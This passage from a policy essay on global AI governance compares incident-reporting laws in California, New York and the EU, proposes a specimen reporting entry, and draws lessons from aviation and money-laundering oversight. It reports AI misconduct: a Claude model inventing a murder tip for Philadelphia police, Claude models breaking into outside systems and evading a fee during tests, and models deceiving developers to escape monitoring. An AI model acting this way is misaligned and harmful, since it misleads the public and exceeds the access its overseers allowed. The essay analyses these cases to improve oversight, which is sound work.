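The United States is also building its own coalitions. A week after Paris, it joined nine other countries in signing the San Francisco Declaration, which aims to stop the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive AI technology (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). Japan and the United Kingdom signed both declarations and could be useful go-betweens, but a pact to keep technology away from rivals has a very different aim from a common safety test.

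After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. In *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and that China, in its account of the talks, said AI should remain "always under human control".

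The two rivals have in one respect gone further on incidents than the Paris signatories, who only saw value in exploring a mechanism. A channel between two governments is easier to set up and may matter more in an emergency. But it gives auditors in other countries no test to run, and those countries have no say in what the two governments tell each other.

Amodei's proposal to exclude China makes some sense, because detailed methods for testing whether a model can help with biological weapons are sensitive, and governments that already share intelligence could agree on them faster. But developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek would have no part in writing the rules and less reason to follow them. One compromise would be to keep the sensitive tests within a small group and agree on incident reports and basic terms with everyone. Judging by its title, Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals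 a widening US-China divide* gives little reason to expect even that limited agreement soon, though the talks in Shenzhen came later.

Some US allies also worry about American leadership. Days before the lunch in Evian, the Trump administration had forced Anthropic to cut off international access to its Mythos and Fable models, citing national security. PYMNTS reports that this heightened fears in Europe and Canada of an American "kill switch". Governments that had just seen the US block foreign access to AI models would naturally hesitate to let it lead the body that sets the rules.

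### Rules and capacity

Many poorer countries think a playbook of rules alone would meet only half their needs. The South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, said in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) that AI is "first and foremost a development issue" for them. It warned that these countries risked becoming dependent on foreign systems, including some trained on their own national data, and that a handful of large economies could not decide for everyone how to govern AI.

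The argument for this is practical as well as political. A country with no computing power and no testers has to trust a foreign laboratory's finding that a model is safe, even if the laboratory never tested the model in that country's languages. The speaker who gave the figures on computing power argued that the owners of the infrastructure also have more influence over which risks and languages anyone measures.

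Several of the proposals call for funding or computing power. Bogantes Zamora and Finlay want a trust fund to pay for participation, like the one that supports the UN's climate science panel. Participants in Bridgetown proposed regional pools of AI chips that would give every country a basic level of computing power, and Guterres has called for a global fund for AI capacity. These are requests, and the Paris signatories made no comparable financial promise.

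Barbados' prime minister, Mia Mottley, agreed that a frontier developer should pay if its agent hacked a bank in Barbados, and that her government should be able to cut off a model in an emergency. She wanted this to be "a condition of the sale". A small country has little bargaining power over such terms on its own, but a developer would find it harder to refuse a clause that many countries put in their contracts.

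Funding could delay the rules if governments insisted on settling both together. But a UN text needs broad support, and most UN members are developing countries. A playbook that gave them duties without the means to carry them out might fail in the General Assembly, or pass and go unused.

### Whether progress needs a crisis

Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that fast progress towards global AI governance may become politically possible only in a crisis, when the consequences of doing nothing are too serious to ignore.

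There is some evidence for this. Basel III followed the financial crisis of 2008, and the Nuremberg Code followed atrocities. Concern without a disaster has so far achieved less. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI during the UN General Assembly's high-level week in 2026, up from three in 2017. Two months later, Guterres was still asking countries to begin discussions. The breach at Hugging Face was serious enough to make headlines, but the White House accord that followed was voluntary.

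Rules that governments write in a crisis may also be poor, because officials use whatever ideas are available and focus on preventing a repeat of the latest disaster. After a major cyberattack by an AI agent, for example, they might agree on strict rules for agents and overlook biological weapons.

The Atlantic Council replies that "technical cooperation need not wait" for political agreement. Experience partly supports this. The international testing network has already run joint exercises without a treaty, and companies have filed reports under the Hiroshima process though no law requires them to. Institutes could agree on a common incident form in the same way, try it on a few past incidents and correct the fields that people misunderstand.

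The institutes can't make a developer fill in the form or delay a model that fails a test. Those steps need a law, a contract or a government willing to close its market. But the institutes' technical work makes those steps easier, because a legislature can adopt a working test much faster than it can invent one. If Chatham House is right about the crisis, governments will have very little time to write anything when it comes, and how well they respond will depend heavily on what the institutes have already tried.

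## What a shared playbook would have to specify

An institute that wants to try out part of a playbook must first decide what an entry should contain. An instruction to "report serious incidents promptly" would be little better than a principle, because two developers could both follow it in good faith and report very different events. A usable playbook must settle at least ten questions. The table gives the main choice for each and suggests an answer that an auditor could check.

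| Item | Main choice | A version an auditor could check |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | By training compute, by ability or by use | Models above 10^26 operations, plus any agent that can act on other people's systems |
| Definitions | One shared meaning, or each country's own | A glossary that overrides local usage in shared reports |
| Requirements | A pass mark, or only a duty to measure and disclose | No copy of the weights without two approvals |
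| Test method | One fixed test, or any test that meets set conditions | A common set of tasks, with local tasks scored separately |
| Evidence | A summary, or the underlying records | Dated logs, kept for five years, from which the auditor picks the sample |
| Assessors | The developer, a firm it hires or a public body | A firm that independent directors appoint and that did not design the controls |
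| Incident reports | What counts, when the clock starts and who hears | The specimen entry below |
| Mutual recognition | Accept another country's verdict, accept only its evidence, or repeat the work | Accept the test records and judge them locally |
| Revision | On fixed dates, or whenever somebody sees a need | A yearly review, with old and new tests run side by side once |
| Consequences | Publicity, lost contracts, fines or a closed market | Publication of every failed audit, and a national regulator that can stop a release |

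### Scope, pass marks and recognition

Lawmakers usually decide which models to cover by training compute, because developers can estimate it before training starts. The threshold is ten times higher in California and New York than in the EU, so a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would be covered in the EU but not in either state. SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), gives state officials sensible criteria for revising the threshold: developers should be able to tell in advance whether the law covers them, the calculation should be simple, and outsiders should be able to verify the result. But outsiders can rarely verify training compute, because developers seldom publish it. Compute is also a poor measure of what a model can reach, since a small model with a web browser can fill in a form on a police website and a much larger one without tools can't.

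The playbook could avoid the loophole in New York City's hiring law by having every large developer declare each year which of its models fall under which entries and explain why it left any out.

Governments will probably find pass marks the hardest item to agree on, but they can compare results without shared ones. A playbook could fix the test and the scale and let each country choose its own limit. If a model scores 7 on a shared test of how much it helps users make biological weapons, a country with a limit of 6 would block it and a country with a limit of 8 would not, and both could rely on the same records. This arrangement is the most realistic form of mutual recognition, because a government can accept foreign evidence without giving up the decision. It won't work for some items, such as the rules for protecting model weights, which have to be equally strict everywhere because a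 thief will choose the data centre with the weakest protection.

California and New York already have a template for recognizing another government's incident-reporting rules. It covers only federal rules, but any country could write the same clause for foreign ones. Under California's SB 53, the state's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law or guidance document whose incident rules are at least as strict as California's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal rules instead. Meeting them satisfies California's reporting rules, and breaking them violates California law. The office must withdraw the designation if the federal rules no longer qualify. New York has a similar clause but also requires developers to send the state a copy of each report when they file it with the federal authorities, according to IRMI, a publisher on risk and insurance.

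### What counts as an incident, and when the clock starts

SB 53 recognises four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Somebody gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or takes them without authority, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and does harm.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
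- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour don't count.

New York uses the same four, which appear in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law, in relation to transparency* (2026), the January bill that rewrote the RAISE Act. The governor signed the final version on 27 March. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley, highlights the 72-hour deadline as a marked departure from California's 15 days.

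The EU has two sets of rules for reporting serious AI incidents. Article 73 of the AI Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers providers of high-risk systems such as hiring tools. They must report any incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. They have between two and 15 days to report, depending on the type and severity of the incident, according to the law firm Jones Walker. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the Code of Practice adds deadlines.

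| | California | New York | EU, high-risk systems | EU, most capable models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Catastrophic harm, injury from stolen weights or loss of control, and some deception of the developer | The same | Death, serious harm, disrupted infrastructure, breach of fundamental-rights law | Similar harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of weights |
| When the clock starts | The developer discovers the incident | The developer determines that it happened, or has facts that support a reasonable belief | The provider becomes aware of it | The provider becomes aware of its model's involvement |
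| How long it runs | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for most others | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for most others |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | A national authority | The AI Office |
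| In force in July 2026 | Yes | No | No | Yes, but not yet enforceable |

The American definitions leave out some alarming events. If a foreign intelligence service stole a frontier model's weights, the theft would not count as a critical safety incident in California until someone was hurt, and by then the weights could be on thousands of machines. The European Code treats the theft itself as reportable.

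When a reporting period starts can matter as much as how long it lasts. Suppose an engineer finds troubling logs on a Monday, and the company's lawyers conclude the following Monday that the event meets the legal definition of an incident. If the logs were enough for a reasonable belief, the New York report would be due by the first Thursday. California's law doesn't define "discovering" an incident, so the company could argue that its 15 days began with the lawyers' conclusion. The California report would then be due 19 days after the New York one.

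### The false tip in Philadelphia

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent a tip to the Philadelphia police website for unsolved murders. It claimed to "have information regarding this case" and invented a sighting of a person who matched the description near the street named on the page.

ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that Anthropic had set an AI model to make up example tasks and perform them on randomly chosen webpages. Its instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but they didn't rule out submitting forms. Anthropic found the false tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The police found the tip marked as spam. It had never reached homicide investigators, but the police still called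 the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the tip among cases that had "minimal real-world impact". Other cases in this group included running commands on a server through a software flaw and getting around a fee to access data. The company notified each government agency involved and briefed the White House. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that Anthropic did not say how many incidents there were, how many transcripts it had reviewed or how often such behaviour occurred.

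None of the four sets of rules would have required a report of the tip, even if all of them had been in force.

Anthropic has not published Haiku 4.5's training compute, so outsiders can't tell whether it is a frontier model under California law. Even if it is, the tip would not meet the state's definition of an incident, because it hurt nobody and the model misled the police rather than its developer. The same is true under New York's definition. If the tip had gone to a police force in Rotterdam, Article 73 would not have applied, because a model practising on random webpages is not a high-risk system, and neither would the rules for the most capable models, because no serious harm followed.

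The regimes would have treated a slightly worse outcome differently. If detectives had believed the tip and arrested an innocent man, he might have spent a week in jail without bodily injury. California and New York would still not have required a report, but a European regulator might have considered the arrest a breach of fundamental rights, if the European rules covered the model.

The reporting deadlines would have mattered if the tip had counted as a reportable incident. Anthropic told the police nine days after finding the tip, which is within California's 15 days and the EU's usual 15, but six days after New York's deadline of 1 October. However, the police waited 81 days in total, and Anthropic did not know about the tip for the first 72. No reporting deadline that starts at discovery would have shortened those 72 days.

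Another failure of detection appears in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which covers four cases in which Claude models got into outside organisations' systems during security tests. The company found three by searching about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought the model could have reached the internet. It missed the fourth, from January, until August, when it was assembling transcripts to share with METR and discovered that another set of tests had also been online. A misconfiguration had given internet access to tests that staff believed were offline. Developers following a rule to review "all runs with internet access" would have missed these tests too, unless somebody checked the network records.

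### A specimen entry

According to the Government of the Netherlands, the Paris signatories thought "material precursor signals of serious harm" were worth sharing. The illustrative entry below shows one way to cover such signals while resolving the differences between the existing laws. No government or company has adopted it.

| Field | Illustrative text |
|---|---|
| Who must report | The developer of any general-purpose model that can act through software tools, whatever its training compute. A deployer reports incidents in its own product and sends the developer a copy. |
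| Serious incident | An AI system causes death, injury, a wrongful arrest or more than $1 million in damage; it enters an outside system without permission; it deceives its developer to escape monitoring; or somebody takes its weights without authority. |
| Minor incident | An AI system sends a public body information it has invented, or submits or changes something on an outsider's system that no person asked for. It does not matter whether its instructions allowed this or whether harm followed. |
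| Search | Within 14 days of each test or internal run, the developer searches it for incidents if network records show contact with an outside address, even if staff believed that access was off. |
| Start of the clock | An employee or contractor has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred. |
| Deadlines | Tell the affected party within 72 hours. Report a serious incident to the home authority within 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in danger, and send a full account within 15 days. Report minor incidents together every three months. |
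| Contents | Dates of the event, the discovery and the report; model version; instructions; what the model did; who was affected; repairs; number of runs searched. |
| Recognition | The home authority forwards serious reports to the other participating authorities within two days. They accept these in place of separate reports. |
| Audit | The auditor picks 200 runs from the network records and compares the dates of the runs with the dates of the searches. |
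| Consequence | The home authority publishes each company's late reports every year. National law sets fines for concealment and repeated delay. |

The clock and the first deadline come from New York, because an affected organisation needs a warning more than a complete explanation. The entry uses California's 15-day deadline for the full account, because that is long enough to work out what happened. The definition of a serious incident draws on the EU's broader approach and includes wrongful arrest because a false tip could easily cause one.

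None of the existing incident rules requires a developer to notify an organisation affected by its model unless lives are in danger, and even then the right public authority to notify might be a different one. The Philadelphia police heard about the tip because Anthropic chose to tell them. Under the specimen entry, Anthropic would have searched the run by 1 August and, if the search found the tip, told the police by 4 August, 17 days after the model sent the tip.

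Anthropic's figures suggest that two weeks is feasible even for a company that runs millions of tests. After finding the fourth break-in, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, just under 2% of the total. A developer that searched continuously would have far fewer transcripts to process at once.

The entry has weak points. A search can fail to recognise an incident, so an auditor should sometimes plant one, as in the test of Anthropic's monitoring described earlier. The limit of $1 million is arbitrary. The category of minor incidents could produce many trivial reports, so the entry collects them into quarterly batches. If a company's batches were still too large to read, the authority could ask for totals and a random sample.

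A shared playbook would also have to specify which details of an incident to make public. Anthropic withheld the names of most affected organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. An authority could publish the type of incident and the number of days it took to find, without naming the website. SB 53 similarly exempts incident reports from public-records requests and requires the state to publish anonymised totals each year from January 2027.

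### Lessons from civil aviation

Because airlines cross borders, governments had to agree on common safety standards. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), now a United Nations agency with 193 member states, adopts these standards. A country that can't or won't follow a standard must notify ICAO of the difference, and ICAO tells the other members. Countries must also recognise each other's pilot licences and certificates of airworthiness, as long as the requirements behind them are at least as strict as the international minimum.

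Many countries did not follow the standards, often without declaring it, so in 1999 ICAO began compulsory audits of how countries supervise aviation. Its auditors examine, among other things, a country's laws, the training of its inspectors, and whether the inspectors fix the problems they find. ICAO publishes the scores and marks the most dangerous gaps as significant safety concerns.

ICAO's audit of Thailand led to change even though ICAO could not fine the country, because other countries controlled access to their airports. After ICAO warned of serious weaknesses in 2015, Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights. Thailand set up a new aviation regulator and made its airlines requalify for their certificates, and ICAO lifted its warning in October 2017.

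Flying has also become much safer worldwide, but this is weak evidence for the audits, because most of the improvement came before them and much of it came from better engines, navigation and training. *Airline safety* (Barnett and Reig Torra, 2024) estimates that one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings between 1968 and 1977, and one for every 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022.

The duty to declare differences would be easy to apply to AI. A country that can't require outside audits until 2029 could still join the playbook by declaring that difference and the date. Foreign buyers would know not to rely on reports from that country's developers until then. The EU could also declare that its rules on fundamental rights go further than the common text.

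Aviation's approach to investigation is also worth copying. Countries investigate accidents and serious near misses to prevent future accidents, separately from any effort to assign blame. An equivalent body for AI would be able to read the transcripts from Philadelphia and ask why nobody had thought to rule out form submissions. Prosecutors would still need their own powers, because otherwise a developer could use a frank report to shield itself from prosecution.

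Other parts of aviation oversight don't carry over to AI. A country can refuse an aircraft permission to land, but people there can still reach a banned model over the internet. A plane crash is hard to miss, while Anthropic took 72 days to notice a form its own model had sent. An aviation audit can remain useful for several years because countries change their inspection systems slowly, but a developer may replace its best model within weeks.

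### Lessons from money-laundering reviews

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), one of the precedents that Brookings recommends for AI, offers a better model for measuring results. Reviewers from other countries evaluate whether each country follows FATF's 40 recommendations. Since 2013 they have graded separately whether a country has the right laws and powers and whether these work. A country with an excellent law against money laundering but no convictions would get good grades for its laws and bad grades for their effectiveness.

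The reviews have changed what countries write into law. In 2022, FATF reported that 76% of the countries it had assessed had satisfactorily put its recommendations in place, up from 36% in 2012, but that countries did much worse on whether the measures worked. An ISO 42001 certificate can likewise show that measures are in place without showing that they work. A playbook should therefore grade a country's rules separately from their results. For incident reporting, the grade for rules could depend on whether the law sets a deadline, and the grade for results on how many days companies took to find and report a sample of incidents.

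Countries take FATF's grades seriously because a bad review can put them on its "grey list" of places under increased monitoring, and banks and investors notice. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, estimated that a listing reduced the money flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of its GDP. That risk gives governments a strong reason to cooperate, but a listing can also badly hurt people who had nothing to do with the failure.

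An AI grey list would run into the same problem as a blacklist, since few companies could stop using American or Chinese models. FATF's fourth round of reviews also took about ten years, which is too slow for AI. It would be better to review each country every few years and collect the incident figures every quarter.

### Objections

One objection is that a text nearly every country can sign tends to be vague, as the declaration in New Delhi was. This is true of pass marks, since governments that tried to negotiate one limit for biological risk would probably end up with a very high limit or none. They have less reason to disagree about the fields on an incident form. A playbook can also set a minimum and let countries exceed it, as the aviation standards do, though companies may then lobby governments to treat the minimum as the maximum. If countries declare where they depart from the playbook,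 voters can see what their government has left out, which reduces this danger. It doesn't remove the danger, because a country could honestly declare that it ignores half the playbook.

**Rules frozen around immature tests.** *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the American advocacy group ARI, criticises the Californian law as hard to update. State officials will recommend changes to its definitions every year, but only the legislature can make them. ARI argues that a federal law should let agencies start formal standard-setting and hold companies to the resulting standards. New York gave its new office the power to write rules, which may prove faster.

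A playbook could keep its definitions and duties in a main text that changes rarely, and put each test in an annex with an expiry date. A test that nobody renewed within a year would become "report only". Developers would still run it and publish the score, but the score would no longer decide whether a model passed. Anthropic's DNA-screening test could have been retired this way. But this could leave a dangerous ability without a binding test, so regulators would need to rely on expert judgement until a replacement was ready.

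**Authorship by the companies.** Developers have information that regulators could not easily get. Nobody outside Anthropic could have guessed that a two-stage search would reduce 481 million transcripts to 9.2 million, and anyone setting a search deadline needs such figures. But developers also have an interest in defining an incident in a way that excludes most of their own mistakes. Companies should therefore supply evidence on what is feasible and leave governments to decide what counts as an incident. Governments should also hear from organisations affected by incidents, such as the Philadelphia police, whose main complaint was about a delay that no current law would have prevented. Publishing each drafter's employer and the reasons for rejecting comments would make it easier to see who influenced the text.

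**Capacity of small states.** A country with three officials working on AI can't test frontier models, accredit auditors and investigate incidents. Mutual recognition helps by letting it use a larger country's test records, but also makes it depend on foreign judgements about which risks to measure. The Atlantic Council warns that governance could become "an exported product". The regional bodies in its plan could reduce that dependence.

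Groups of countries in East Africa and the Caribbean already share aviation safety oversight bodies. A regional office for AI could similarly receive incident reports for ten countries, test systems in local languages and file one set of differences from the playbook for all of them. Large developers could fund the office through a fee. A fee of 0.01% of annual revenue would be $5 million a year for a company with revenue of $50 billion.
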